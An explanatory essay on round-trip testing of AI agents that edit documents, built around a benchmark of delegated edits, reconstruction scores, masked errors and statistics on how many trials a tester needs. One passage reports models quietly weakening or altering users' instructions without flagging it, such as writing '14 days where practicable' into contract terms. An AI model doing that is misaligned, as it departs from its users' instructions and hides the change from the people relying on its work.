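In a relay, each round trip starts from the file that the last one restored. Let $\hat{s}_0 = s$ be the original. Round trip $i$ has its own forward edit and inverse edit:

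$$t_i = M(\hat{s}_{i-1}; x_i^{\rightarrow}), \qquad \hat{s}_i = M(t_i; x_i^{\leftarrow}).$$

The reconstruction score after $k$ edits compares the latest restored file with the original from the very start:

$$\mathrm{RS@}k = \mathrm{sim}(s, \hat{s}_{k/2}).$$

Every round trip contains two edits, so $k$ is always even, and RS@20 is the score after ten round trips.

Suppose an agent splits the four-entry ledger by category, merges it again and loses the laptop charger. RS@2 is 0.75. It then converts the amounts to euros and back without a mistake. RS@4 stays at 0.75 because the charger is still missing. In the next round trip it turns the $210 hotel bill into $120, and RS@6 drops to 0.50. The change in score between two round trips therefore roughly measures the new damage. If one round trip scrambles the order of the entries and the next ends by sorting them by date, the score goes back up.

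Half of the edits in a relay are undos, which users seldom request. RS@20 is measured after ten changes that somebody might want and ten reversals, and either could have caused the losses, so it does not predict the state of a file after 20 ordinary requests.

### The main experiment

Laban and colleagues ran relays of ten round trips with 19 models. The OpenAI models ranged from a November 2024 version of GPT 4o to GPT 5.4, from March 2026. Each model received a file of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, along with 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of unrelated documents on a similar subject, to imitate a cluttered folder. The model had no tools and wrote out the new version of the file in a single response. Each relay went through all the edits for its file in random order, then reshuffled them and started again.

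Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with an average score of 80.9 after 20 edits. Claude 4.6 Opus scored 73.1 and GPT 5.4 scored 71.5. GPT 4o, the oldest of the OpenAI models, scored 14.7.

Results varied widely by field. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the researchers' 98% bar for readiness in 11 of the 52 fields. Python programming was the clearest success, and Microsoft reported an average loss of less than 1% there. Laban and colleagues link this to training, since developers can automatically check a model's answers in programming and other highly structured fields.

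They also used single round trips by GPT 5.2 to look for features that made a file harder to preserve. The model averaged 97.3 on science and engineering files and 89.9 on everyday ones, such as recipes. It did better on repetitive files and worse on natural prose. Edits that involved splitting and merging, like the ledger example, scored slightly lower than others, but the correlation was only −0.08, which explains less than 1% of the variation, so a tester can't predict much from the type of edit alone.

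### Why one round trip does not predict ten

Extrapolating from one round trip assumes that the agent keeps the same share of the file each time. If it keeps 91.5%, ten round trips would leave $0.915^{10}$, or 41%. The last column of the table applies this calculation to seven of the models.

| Model | RS@2 | RS@20 | RS@20 if every round trip kept the same share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 72 |
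| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 56 |
| GPT 5.2 | 92.7 | 66.1 | 47 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 39 |
| GPT 5.1 | 90.8 | 60.5 | 38 |
| GPT 4.1 | 88.9 | 49.5 | 31 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 41 |

All seven models scored 7 to 25 points higher than the calculation suggests. The ranking also changed. GPT 5 was slightly ahead of Kimi K2.5 after one round trip and 16 points behind it after ten.

Part of the reason may be how each model's losses are spread across files. Imagine two agents that both average 91.5 after one round trip. Agent A loses 8.5% of every file each time, so it ends at 41. Agent B never damages half of its files but loses 17% of the other half each time. The damaged half ends at about 16 and the undamaged half stays at 100, for an average of 58. In general, if file $j$ keeps a share $r_j$ on every round trip, then

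$$\overline{r_j^{10}} \ge \left(\overline{r_j}\right)^{10},$$

where the bar is an average over files. The two sides are equal only if every file has the same $r_j$. A single round trip reveals the average of the $r_j$, but the result after ten also depends on how much they differ.

The failure counts fit this explanation. Kimi K2.5 lost at least 10 points in the first round trip in 18.5% of its runs. If that risk had been the same for every run in all ten round trips, 87% of runs would have had at least one such loss by the end, but only 61.3% did. GPT 5 had a lower first-round rate of 14.9%, which would have led to 80% by the end, and the actual figure was 71.5%. Kimi's large losses therefore seem to have been more concentrated in certain files, while GPT 5's spread to files that had survived the first round trip. Repetition probably also helped every model, because most files had fewer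 than ten edits, so some edits were used twice.

Short tests can mislead in other kinds of agent work too. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) had nine older models follow a hidden chain of links, where each link revealed only the next one. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with chains of two and four steps, 87% of the time with eight, and 13% with 16. If each step had the same chance of success, 87% at eight steps would imply 76% at 16, so even a curve fitted to the three shorter lengths would not have predicted the drop to 13%. Mittal's results are weak evidence of how fast files degrade, because a single mistake fails the whole task, whereas a reconstruction score gives credit for whatever survives. But they are another reason for testers to run relays about as long as the work they want to delegate.

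### A few large losses

Most individual files don't degrade gradually, even though the averages do. Critical failures, the round trips that lose at least 10 points, accounted for 80.9% of GPT 5.4's total losses, the smallest share of any model, and for 97% of the weakest model's.

| Model | Runs with a critical failure in the first round trip | Runs with at least one in ten round trips | Share of all losses |
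|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5% | 38.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 13.7% | 49.7% | 86.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 13.9% | 55.2% | 80.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.5% | 61.3% | 87.2% |
| GPT 5 | 14.9% | 71.5% | 92.9% |

Very few of Gemini 3.1 Pro's files scored near its average of 80.9. Critical failures lowered its score by an average of 19.2 points per run, but they occurred in only 38.1% of runs, so the affected runs lost about 50 points each on average. Smaller losses totaled about 3 points per run. A user would therefore be more likely to find a file nearly intact or badly damaged than one missing a fifth of its content.

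For this reason, a tester should report how many runs had a critical failure as well as the average score. Saving every intermediate file also helps. If the score is 97 after eight edits and 60 after ten, most of the damage happened in the fifth round trip, and the tester can read the three files involved instead of all 21.

A large drop in score can occur even when the agent's edited file is sound. The researchers' failure labels included invented content and arithmetic mistakes, but also syntax errors and skipped inverse edits. If an agent splits the ledger correctly and then fails to merge it, the score drops sharply even though the treasurer has three good category files. The 13.9% for GPT 5.4 is therefore the rate at which round trips failed badly, and the rate for forward edits alone could be lower.

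### Deleted and altered content

An agent can damage a file by leaving things out or by getting them wrong. Laban and colleagues separated the two by counting elements, such as ledger entries or recipe ingredients, in the 38 fields where such a count made sense. Let $n$ be the number of elements in the original, $\hat{n}$ the number in the restored file, and $R$ the reconstruction score from 0 to 1. With $c = \min(\hat{n}/n,\, 1)$, the loss splits into two parts:

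$$1 - R = \underbrace{(1 - c)}_{\text{deleted}} + \underbrace{(c - R)}_{\text{altered}}.$$

If the laptop charger is missing from the four-entry ledger, $c$ and $R$ are both 0.75, and the whole loss counts as deletion. If all four entries are there but the charger's price is wrong, $c$ is 1 and the whole loss counts as alteration.

Deletion made up 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, two of the weakest models, but only 22% to 27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet, where alteration accounted for the rest. Counting entries before and after an edit is a quick way to find missing ones, and it would catch much of the damage from a weak model, but it would miss most of the damage from a strong one.

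The count can misclassify deletion as alteration. If the agent drops the charger and invents a taxi fare, the ledger still has four entries, so the formula records no deletion. The researchers also labelled individual failures separately, which avoids this problem, and found a smaller difference between models. Deletion's share ranged from 28% for Claude 4.6 Opus to 43% for GPT 4o. Under both methods, the stronger models mostly alter content, but the labels suggest that weak models alter a lot of it too.

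### Longer files, clutter and repeated edits

Laban and colleagues varied the conditions of the experiment to see what made the losses worse. These are the results for GPT 5.4.

| Condition | RS@2 | RS@20 |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| The same, without unrelated documents | 94.7 | 77.8 |
| The same, with basic tools | 89.2 | 68.3 |
| Files of about 1,000 tokens, five fields | 97.3 | 91.4 |
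| Files of about 10,000 tokens, the same five fields | 90.1 | 59.9 |
| A mix of edits, one file per field | 94.7 | 66.9 |
| One edit repeated, the same files | 94.0 | 87.1 |

The experiments used different sets of files, so each variation's score should be compared only with its own counterpart. For example, the 91.4 for short files and the 71.5 in the main experiment come from tests in different fields with different amounts of clutter.

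To test the effect of file size, the researchers took one long file in each of five fields, including accounting and calendars, and removed entries to make shorter versions. They used the same edits at every size. Each extra 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 points after ten. The results are noisy because there were only five files at each size. For example, after one round trip, the 6,000-token files scored 98.7, while the 4,000-token files scored 94.1. But noise is unlikely to explain why the gap between the shortest and longest files grew from 7 points after one round trip to more than 31 after ten. Many real ledgers and reports are longer than 10,000 tokens.

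Removing unrelated documents raised GPT 5.4's score by only 0.4 points after one round trip, but by 6.3 after ten. GPT 5.2 gained 8.4 points after ten and GPT 4.1 only 2.8. A tester who ran a single round trip would probably conclude that the documents were harmless. But hiding an agent's own earlier work can hurt performance. When Mittal shortened the history that agents could see during a task, their success fell faster as the number of steps grew.

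The researchers also extended some relays to 100 edits. GPT 5.4's score fell from 72.9 after 20 edits to 58.7 after 100, and GPT 4.1's fell from 49.3 to 33.3. GPT 5.4 lost 27 points over the first 20 edits and another 14 over the next 80. This slower decline may make long relays look safer than they are, because the researchers repeated the existing edits instead of writing new ones.

In a separate experiment with one file from each of 50 fields, four models scored much higher when they repeated a single edit ten times than when they worked through a mix of edits. GPT 5.4 finished 20 points higher with the repeated edit, and the other three models finished 18 to 23 points higher. These figures follow the appendix table, which gives GPT 5.4 a final score of 87.1 with the repeated edit. The appendix text gives 88.5, which the table lists as the score after 16 edits rather than 20.

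A repeated edit probably does most of its damage early. If an agent drops the notes from a ledger when it splits the file, none are left to lose on the second attempt. Converting the same ledger to euros could damage the amounts instead. So a tester who wants to imitate varied work should use varied edits. Laban and colleagues suspect that their main scores would have been even lower with ten or more different edits per file. But for a treasurer who splits the accounts the same way every month, repeating that edit may be the better test.

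The largest losses came from a small image test, in which nine models edited six photographs and the best score after 20 edits was about 30. Comparing this with the text results is unfair, because even a perfect image editor would have lost points. For example, one inverse edit asked the model to turn autumn leaves to a "more spring-like green", which doesn't specify the exact original colours.

PasteBench, a newer image test in *Déjà-VAE* (2026), has a clearer target, which is the starting scene. A model pastes ten objects into the scene one at a time, then removes them in reverse order, and the tester compares the result with the original. A model that pasted nothing would restore the scene perfectly, so PasteBench also counts how many of the ten objects are recognisable at the halfway point. The best method averaged 8.8 objects.

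### How many round trips to run

Because most of the loss comes from occasional large failures, a tester who runs only a few round trips may see none. If a round trip fails badly with probability $p$, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ independent trials is $1 - (1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing one, the tester needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - p)}.$$

At GPT 5.4's first-round failure rate of 13.9%, it takes 21 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of 6.5%, it takes 45. Five clean round trips would not be unusual for either model, since GPT 5.4 would complete five without a failure 47% of the time and Gemini 71% of the time.

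The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate when every trial succeeds. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and solving for $p$ gives approximately

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 30 clean trials, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 10%. Getting that limit down to 1% takes about 300 clean trials. These limits come from dividing 3 by the number of clean trials, an approximation that doesn't work for very small samples. A clean spot check on a single delivered file is only one trial, and the exact upper limit is then 95%.

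Comparing two models' failure rates takes more trials than finding one failure. A tester would need about 260 round trips with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 13.9% and 6.5% at the usual 5% significance level. DELEGATE-52 has 310 sets of documents, which is enough to detect a difference of that size but not a much smaller one.

These numbers are reliable only if the trials are independent and resemble the work the tester cares about. Running one pair of edits 30 times on the same ledger mostly shows how the agent handles that pair on that ledger. The ten round trips in a relay aren't independent either, because they share a file and its accumulated damage. Running one round trip on each of 30 different files gives a better estimate of the first-round failure rate but doesn't measure how losses build up. Measuring both requires relays on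 many files, with each relay counted as one trial.

### Tools, better harnesses and newer models

Many agents now edit files with tools instead of writing out the whole text. Laban and colleagues tested this with four OpenAI models, which could read, write and delete files and run Python code. After 20 edits, the models scored 3 to 9 points lower than they had without tools, with an average drop of about 6. This is surprising because the tools should have given the models an advantage by showing them only the names of unrelated documents, which they could leave unopened.

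The harness had no command for changing a single passage. Its writing tool replaced the entire file, so a model that used it had to copy out every line. The models could have written a Python script to make smaller changes, but GPT 5.4 wrote files by hand in about half of its tasks. A tool for replacing single passages would probably prevent many accidental changes when the user wants one figure corrected. It would help less with splitting a ledger, where nearly every line has to move and a script that sorts the entries would be safer.

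In follow-up notes on the study, Microsoft, where the researchers work, describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test. It says the results don't measure a model's overall capability, its success at tasks or what users get out of it, and don't show that AI systems lack practical value at work. It adds that the basic harness doesn't represent production systems, which can reduce the losses with verification loops and specialised tools. These limits on what the scores mean are reasonable, but Microsoft sells such systems and gives no figures for how much the extra safeguards help. It also puts the loss for strong models at roughly 19% to 34%, which matches the range from Gemini 3.1 Pro to GPT 5.2, but most of the 19 models did worse.

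Other researchers have since tested safeguards of this kind, though not with DELEGATE-52. *PatchWrite* (2026) restricts each manuscript edit to a small range of lines and keeps it only if the document still compiles and passes checks on its evidence. In a test with planted faults, the score for preserving the rest of the manuscript was 1.00 with this method and 0.00 without it. The test used prepared edits, so it shows that the safeguard works but not how well a model would write the edits.

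An agent may also overwrite a colleague's changes if it reads a report that others are editing, works on it for an hour and then saves its own version. *RevGuard* (2026) prevents this by having the agent stage its changes under a contract that it can't loosen while it works. In stress tests across several models, the contracts blocked every planted fault, while coarser patches let through more than 100 in each set of tests. Safe replacement of the whole file rarely succeeded.

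*DocOps* (2026) tested several combinations of model and harness on office documents, and performance fell substantially when a task required the agent to keep track of many dependent steps. The multi-step tests in *LEDGER* (2026), a system for editing long documents, stop at three to five dependent edits, too few to show the kind of build-up that Laban and colleagues found.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published DELEGATE-52 scores for models released since April. Current models would probably score higher, since OpenAI's models improved from 14.7 to 71.5 in 16 months. *WordInferBench* includes the newer GPT-5.5 and checks whether agents leave the rest of a Word document unchanged, but each run starts with a clean copy, so damage can't accumulate.

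*Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026) gives the most precise recent result, though for a very different kind of file. It tested whether models could change a program's behavior by editing the compiled file directly, where one wrong bit can break the program. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 989 of 1,000 runs. In ten of the 11 failures, it edited the right part of the program but got a single bit wrong. If failures were independent, an agent with that failure rate would have about a 20% chance of making at least one mistake in 20 edits. However, eight of the 11 failures came from one type of request, making the program start rejecting values below a minimum, so a user's risk would depend heavily on how often their work included that kind of change.

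## How a faulty edit can pass the check

When the restored file matches the original, the tester knows that the agent's two steps cancelled each other out. Many wrong edits cancel out too. Let $F$ stand for what the agent does to the file when it receives the forward edit, and $B$ for what it does when it receives the inverse edit. The user keeps $F(s)$, and the check passes if

$$B(F(s)) = s.$$

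A comparator that can't detect some kinds of differences can also pass a restored file that doesn't match the original. Even a byte-for-byte comparison would miss the failures below.

### Two mistakes that cancel

Suppose $F$ and $B$ are both perfect. Now take any distortion $P$ of the edited file that can be reversed exactly, such as doubling every amount or swapping two payees. An agent that applies $P$ after $F$ delivers $P(F(s))$, which is wrong. If it also undoes $P$ before applying $B$, the restored file is

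$$B(P^{-1}(P(F(s)))) = B(F(s)) = s.$$

The score is 1 for every original, however bad $P$ is, so a perfect score does not establish that the edited file is correct. There are also many such distortions. Even five possible originals can be matched one-to-one with their five correct edited files in 120 ways. Each matching earns a perfect score when followed by its inverse, but only one is the edit the user wanted.

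Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, proved a version of this argument for CycleGAN, a system that learns to convert images from one type to another and back. CycleGAN also requires the converted images, as a group, to look like real examples of the target type. A similar requirement for ledgers would rule out doubling every amount, since the accounts would look too expensive. But it wouldn't rule out distortions that leave the overall mix unchanged, such as swapping the amounts of two similar train journeys. The paper also proves the converse, that any two pairs of conversions that pass perfectly differ by exactly one distortion of this kind. A perfect score therefore narrows the edit down to the right one or a reshuffled version of it, and more test files of the same kind can't narrow it further.

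One reason a real agent might undo its own distortion is that the same mistaken belief can drive both the edit and its reversal. Suppose a treasurer asks an agent to convert a $1,000 grant to euros. The correct rate is 0.92, which gives €920, but the agent uses 0.95 and writes €950.

| Rate used on the way back | Restored amount | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | $1,000.00 | Pass |
| 0.92 | $1,032.61 | Fail |

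The treasurer's file is wrong by €30 in both cases. The check exposes the mistake only if the agent takes the rate for the return conversion from the inverse instruction, not from the edited file. If the agent wrote "converted at 0.95" at the top of the edited file, a fresh session will follow that note and restore $1,000. If the rate appears in neither place, the model may recall the same wrong figure twice, because a fresh session doesn't change what it learned in training. Testers should therefore put every value they know into the inverse instruction. The records that make other edits reversible have a similar weakness, since the agent writes them.

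Researchers in quantum computing have the same problem. Nobody can work out the correct output of a large quantum program on an ordinary computer, so they run the program, run it in reverse, and check whether the machine returns to its starting state. Proctor, Rudinger and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the Capabilities of Quantum Computers*, point out that systematic errors in the two halves can cancel exactly, even if the forward run was far from its target. They write that the simple version of the test checks whether a process can be reversed, "not whether a desired evolution can be implemented accurately". *Quantum Error Management in Practice* (2026) uses a test of this kind and treats its success rate as an optimistic estimate of how well the forward half ran.

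Proctor and colleagues propose inserting a randomly chosen step with a known effect between the two halves, so that the second half can't undo the first half's errors in every version of the test. *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (2026) describes a related method that runs each circuit in 64 randomised versions so that errors in the two halves add up instead of cancelling.

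A tester could apply this idea to files. Before the return step, the tester adds a payment of €92 to the edited file, which should come back as $100. An agent that wrongly converts at 0.95 returns $96.84 and fails the check. This works only if the tester can calculate what the inserted change should become. None of these quantum studies involved file edits, so it is unknown how many errors this method would catch in an agent's work.

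### Errors that the return step erases

The agent doesn't need to make a second mistake for the first to disappear, as with the misfiled hotel in the four-entry ledger. Suppose it splits a ledger of 300 entries by category and puts 12 of them in the wrong files, with every date, payee and amount intact. Merging by date again restores the ledger perfectly, because the merge uses only the dates. If $t$ is the correct edited file and $t'$ the one the agent delivered, then

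$$t' \neq t, \qquad B(t') = B(t) = s.$$

A masked error is an error in the edited file that leaves no trace in the restored file. No comparator can find it, because the original and restored files are identical. More round trips don't help, because each one starts from a clean file. An agent could misfile a different 12 entries in each of ten splits and still finish with an RS@20 of 1.

Requiring edits to be reversible doesn't prevent masked errors. The rule ensures that two different originals never produce the same correct edited file, but a masked error occurs when a right and a wrong edited file both convert back to the same original.

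Software testers call this problem failed error propagation, in which a fault corrupts a program's data but a later step removes the difference. Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2020) give a small example in *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs*. A program should add 2 to a number but multiplies it by 3 instead. With an input of 5, it gets 15 instead of 7. The next step takes the remainder after dividing by 4, which is 3 in both cases, so the output is correct. With an input of 4, the same fault changes the output from 2 to 0.

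The more information a step discards, the more errors it can hide. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018) describes a measure of this called squeeziness, which Clark and Hierons devised. For a step $f$ with input $I$ and output $O$,

$$S(f) = H(I) - H(O),$$

where $H$ is entropy, the amount of information in bits. Clark and Hierons found a strong correlation between squeeziness and the masking of faults. If each of the 300 ledger entries could land in any of three category files, the filing could carry up to $300 \log_2 3$, or about 475 bits. Merging by date discards all of them, and the treasurer asked for the split precisely to get that information.

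The rate at which faults vanish varies widely between software studies. Jahangirova and colleagues measured a rate of 0% for real faults in Java when they tested one function at a time, and 11.4% when they ran a complete program. The highest rate in the earlier studies they list is 78%, in a C program with 12 real faults. An inverse edit reworks the whole file, so it is more like running a complete program than testing one function. But ordinary program steps aren't designed to restore an earlier state, so these figures give only a rough idea of what to expect from an agent.

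The tester can sometimes expose an error by making the inverse edit depend on the part of the forward edit's result that needs checking. Suppose the original ledger has a category column. The forward edit could tell the agent to remove the column, since the file names now show the category, and the inverse edit could tell it to refill the column from the file names. The 12 misfiled entries then come back with the wrong category, and a comparator that counts matching entries returns 288 out of 300, or 0.96.

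An inverse edit that overwrites a passage also removes any error the agent made there, so the check misses it. Suppose a business asks an agent to change the payment terms in a contract from 60 days to 14, and the agent writes "14 days where practicable". The inverse edit replaces the whole clause to set the terms back to 60 days. The restored contract matches the original and the check passes, even though the edited contract lets a customer pay late by claiming that 14 days wasn't practicable.

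Current models do make changes like this. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, gave 15 models 145 clear business requests, such as drafting negotiated payment terms or writing a personnel policy, and counted how often they weakened or altered the instructions without flagging the change. Claude Opus 5.5 did so on 42.8% of the requests and Claude Fable 5.2 on 29.7%, while the other 13 models averaged 5.8%. These were drafting tasks with no return step, so the figures don't measure how many such changes a round trip would miss. If the inverse edit replaced the altered wording, the round trip would show no difference.

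### Doing nothing, doing half, and lucky repairs

An agent can also pass the check by taking the shortcuts that the design rules try to prevent. If the agent returns the ledger unsplit, the next session receives a single ledger already in date order and returns it. If the agent moves only the travel expenses to their own file, the next session has two files to merge instead of a dozen.

When Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 look for such shortcuts, it found that the models had fully or partly attempted the requested edit in 93.8% of steps. The rate fell to 82.3% where the score was below 20, so most very low scores came from botched work rather than ignored instructions. Among the ten best models, only 1.7% of steps were unchanged, almost empty or unrelated to the request.

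Partial work is the larger concern for anyone relying on a pass. In round trips that scored 98 or more, which the researchers class as perfect, the models only partly completed 9.5% of steps, compared with 16.7% across all scores. Both figures combine forward and inverse steps. If partial completion is equally common in both, nearly one in ten of the round trips classed as perfect left the user with an unfinished edit. The sample covered all 19 models, including the weak ones, so the rate for the best models may well be lower.

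The study also provides little evidence about whether the finished edits were correct, because the judge assessed only whether the agent attempted them. An agent that sorted all 300 entries but misfiled 12 would count as having fully executed the request.

A capable agent can also repair an error during the return step. In the four-entry ledger from earlier, the travel file should list train tickets at $84, a hotel at $210 and a total of $294. Suppose the agent mistypes the hotel as $120 but gets the total right. When it later rebuilds the ledger, it notices that the entries don't add up to the total and works out that the hotel must have cost $210. The restored ledger matches the original, so the check passes even though the treasurer's travel file still has the wrong hotel bill.

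Bad translations can also pass a round-trip check. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a study of errors in multilingual machinery manuals, cites early work in which a bad translation of "tit for tat" came back as perfect English. It also cites evidence that the system translating back can recover the original meaning from a wrong translation, making that translation look right. Better models are presumably better at such repairs, so a rising score could partly reflect a model's skill at guessing what a damaged file used to contain.

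The category column described above can also fail to catch an error if the agent guesses. An agent that finds a hotel in the food file may label it as travel because hotels usually are, whatever the instruction says about file names. Invented category names, such as "Fund A" and "Fund B", would make guessing harder, because a payment's description would no longer reveal its category.

### Do errors usually survive?

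The score measures an agent's ability only if its errors still show in the restored file. Laban and colleagues call this assumption "error faithfulness" and break it into two conditions. First, the inverse step should turn different edited files into different restored files, at least approximately, so that a wrong edit leads to a wrong result. Second, it should be very unlikely to make a mistake that exactly cancels one from the forward step.

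The benchmark's own example, merging a ledger by date, violates the condition about different files. An inverse edit gives different results for different *correct* edited files, or the pair would not be reversible. But the condition also has to hold for faulty edited files, and the design rules don't ensure that.

The researchers argue that language models behave partly at random and so don't produce systematically cancelling errors. This is convincing for slips, since an agent that types 0.95 by accident is unlikely to make the matching slip in a later session. It is much less convincing for mistaken beliefs, which affect both steps. Giving the inverse edit to a different model would remove some of these shared mistakes, though two models may have learned the same wrong rate. It wouldn't help with misfiled entries, since any model that merges by date will erase the misfiling.

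The evidence for the assumption is that when the researchers inspected files with low scores, they consistently found real loss or corruption. This shows that a low score usually indicates a real error, but not how many errors the check misses, because a file with a masked error gets a high score and isn't inspected. Measuring the miss rate requires examining edited files that passed.

*claimcheck* (2026) describes an earlier round-trip check from another field, formal specifications, which state precisely what a program must do. That check accepted all 60 correct specifications, but it also accepted 30% to 60% of each type of incorrect one. The correct specifications were all untouched originals, which may have made them easy to accept. Some of the errors it missed survived the return but went unnoticed in the comparison, so the share that the return erased is unknown.

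Masked errors mostly strengthen DELEGATE-52's main finding, because they make models look better than they are and the models still lost a lot of content. They matter more to a treasurer deciding whether to send out one set of budgets, since a single masked error would make those budgets wrong.

### A failed check has two suspects

If the laptop charger is missing from the restored ledger, the agent may have dropped it during the split or during the merge, and the score is 0.75 either way. If the agent dropped it during the merge, all three category files are correct and the failed check is a false alarm.

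Researchers have tried to distinguish errors in the outward translation from errors in the return translation automatically. *SemMT* (2020), a method for testing machine translation, responds to the criticism that a round trip tests two translation systems instead of one. Its developers read 500 round trips between English and Chinese, found 265 mistranslations, and traced them by hand to the outward or return translation. They then measured how similar the text was before and after each translation, compared this with the usual similarity for correct translations, and blamed the translation that fell further below it. A measure based on sentence meaning found the most outward errors, 74, while one based on matching words was better at finding return errors.

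This approach requires comparing the original with the translation itself. For a file edit, the tester would compare the original file with the edited one, and most of the differences may be changes the user asked for. A tester who could reliably tell those changes from errors would have little need for the round trip.

Rerunning the inverse edit on the same edited file is simpler. If a second fresh session restores the charger, the edited file must have contained it, or enough information to infer it, and the error was probably in the first merge. If several sessions all fail to restore it, the edited file is the most likely cause, though an ambiguous inverse instruction could also make every attempt fail.

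### What happens over 1,000 edits

A worked example shows how these problems combine. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 edits and the tester runs a round trip on each, under these assumptions:

- 5% of the edited files are faulty.
- The return step erases 30% of the faults.
- The comparator catches 90% of the restored files that differ from the original.
- The agent makes a mistake in the return step for 5% of the sound edits.
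- It makes no new mistakes when returning the faulty ones.

The return step erases the fault in 15 of the 50 faulty edits, and the comparator catches 31.5 of the remaining 35. The return step also introduces errors in 47.5 of the 950 sound edits, and the comparator falsely flags 42.75 of those.

| | Alarm | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty edits | 31.5 | 18.5 | 50 |
| Sound edits | 42.75 | 907.25 | 950 |
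| Total | 74.25 | 925.75 | 1,000 |

The tester gets about 74 alarms, 42% of which are for faulty edits. Of the edits that pass, 2.0% are still faulty, so a pass lowers the risk of a fault from one in 20 to one in 50. This reduction is useful, but 18 or 19 faulty files still pass, and the user now has more reason to trust them.

These inputs are illustrative, though some evidence bears on them. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a critical failure in 6.5% of its first round trips, so an error rate of around 5% per step is plausible for long, difficult edits. A check that catches 90% of differences would perform about as well as the better methods in the tests on Word documents, which accepted between 5% and 12% of wrong files. Assuming that the agent makes no new mistakes on faulty edits only simplifies the sums, and dropping that assumption would change the totals by less than one edit.

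The 30% is the least certain number, and the result depends heavily on it. The next table repeats the calculation with the lowest and highest rates from the software studies, and with the 11.4% that Jahangirova and colleagues measured for a complete program.

| Faults erased on return | Alarms | Alarms that point to a faulty edit | Passed edits that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88 | 51% | 0.5% |
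| 11.4% | 83 | 48% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 74 | 42% | 2.0% |
| 78% | 53 | 19% | 4.2% |

In the last row, the check barely improves on the tester's starting fault rate of 5%. It also raises the fewest alarms there, so a tester who judged the agent by the number of alarms would think the agent was doing best when the check was missing the most faults.

A better comparator would help less than one might expect. If it caught every difference, 1.6% of passed edits would still be faulty, because 15 of the 18.5 misses are masked errors. It wouldn't make the alarms more trustworthy either. Let $q$ be the share of edits that are faulty, $m$ the share of faults erased on return, and $b$ the rate of return mistakes on sound edits. The share of alarms that point to a faulty edit is

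$$\frac{q(1-m)}{q(1-m) + (1-q)\,b} = \frac{0.035}{0.035 + 0.0475} \approx 42\%.$$

The comparator's catch rate scales real and false alarms equally, so it doesn't change the share of alarms that are real. Lowering $b$ raises that share, and rerunning the inverse edit after each alarm has this effect and takes little extra work. If return mistakes are independent, only about two of the 43 false alarms would fail again. If all the real faults also fail again, the tester would be left with 33 alarms, 94% of them real. Rerunning would not catch the 18.5 faulty edits that passed, because they never raised an alarm.

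The number of alarms is also a poor measure of how many edits are faulty. An agent whose return step never failed would produce the same 74 alarms if 11.8% of its edits were faulty. So would an agent whose edits were all sound but whose return step failed 8.25% of the time. A user could safely rely on the second agent but would want to avoid the first.

*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in real translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist texts. A model translated 3,000 passages into English and back, and the researchers flagged the fifth of passages whose wording had changed most. Of the 600 flagged passages, 139 (23.2%) had major errors, which was 67.1% of all the major errors. These figures imply a total of about 207 major errors, or 6.9% of the passages. About 68 of those were among the 2,400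 unflagged passages, so 2.8% of the translations that passed had a major error.

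## How round-trip scores compare with direct measures in translation and code

Researchers need an independent measure of the outgoing step to judge how much a round-trip score reveals about it. DELEGATE-52 has none for its edited files, because round trips are meant to make one unnecessary. Translation and code offer better evidence, since people can rate a translation directly and run a program to see whether it works.

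Most researchers have tested how well round trips rank whole systems, and the later results are fairly good. Round trips do much worse on single outputs. This makes them more useful to someone choosing between agents, who needs the ranking to be right on average, than to a treasurer who has just received a split ledger and needs to know whether it has a fault.

### Early tests with translation software

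*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) credits a 1970 article by Richard Brislin on cross-cultural research with establishing back-translation as a way to validate translations. *The Efficacy of Round-trip Translation for MT Evaluation* (Aiken and Park, 2010) quotes a 2004 piece in which Crystal rejects back-translation as unreliable but accepts it for technical documents, where jokes and idioms are rare. A ledger is more like a technical document than a novel, so this exception may matter for delegated files.

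*Round-Trip Translation* (Somers, 2005) reports two tests of whether the method works for machine translation. Somers knew of no earlier published tests. One of the two examined whether round trips could identify the best translation system. Somers sent four texts of about 100 sentences each through each of five free online systems and back. Somers then used BLEU, a measure based on the words and short phrases two texts share, to compare each outgoing translation with a human translation and each returned text with the original.

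Across the 20 pairs of scores, there was almost no correlation (−0.04). The F-score, a related measure of matching words, had a correlation of 0.61. For two of the four texts, the system with the best outgoing translation came fourth or fifth out of five on the round trip.

The other experiment tested whether round trips could show which texts a system would translate well. Somers compared three hard texts with three easy ones (Goldilocks, some Canadian weather forecasts and phrases from a tourist's phrasebook). The outgoing scores were clearly higher for the easy texts, but the round-trip scores were about the same for all six. The BLEU correlation was −0.31. A round trip would therefore have been almost no help to website owners deciding whether their pages were safe to translate by machine.

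Somers blamed word-by-word translation. These systems resorted to it when they could not analyse a sentence, and the return step then produced much the same words again. For example, a sentence that began "All of us here are pleased that the courts have acquitted him" came back from German beginning "Everyone of which here delighted become us that the courts it released have". The German was just as garbled, but about two-thirds of the original words came back, so the returned sentence had a BLEU score of 0.59 out of 1.

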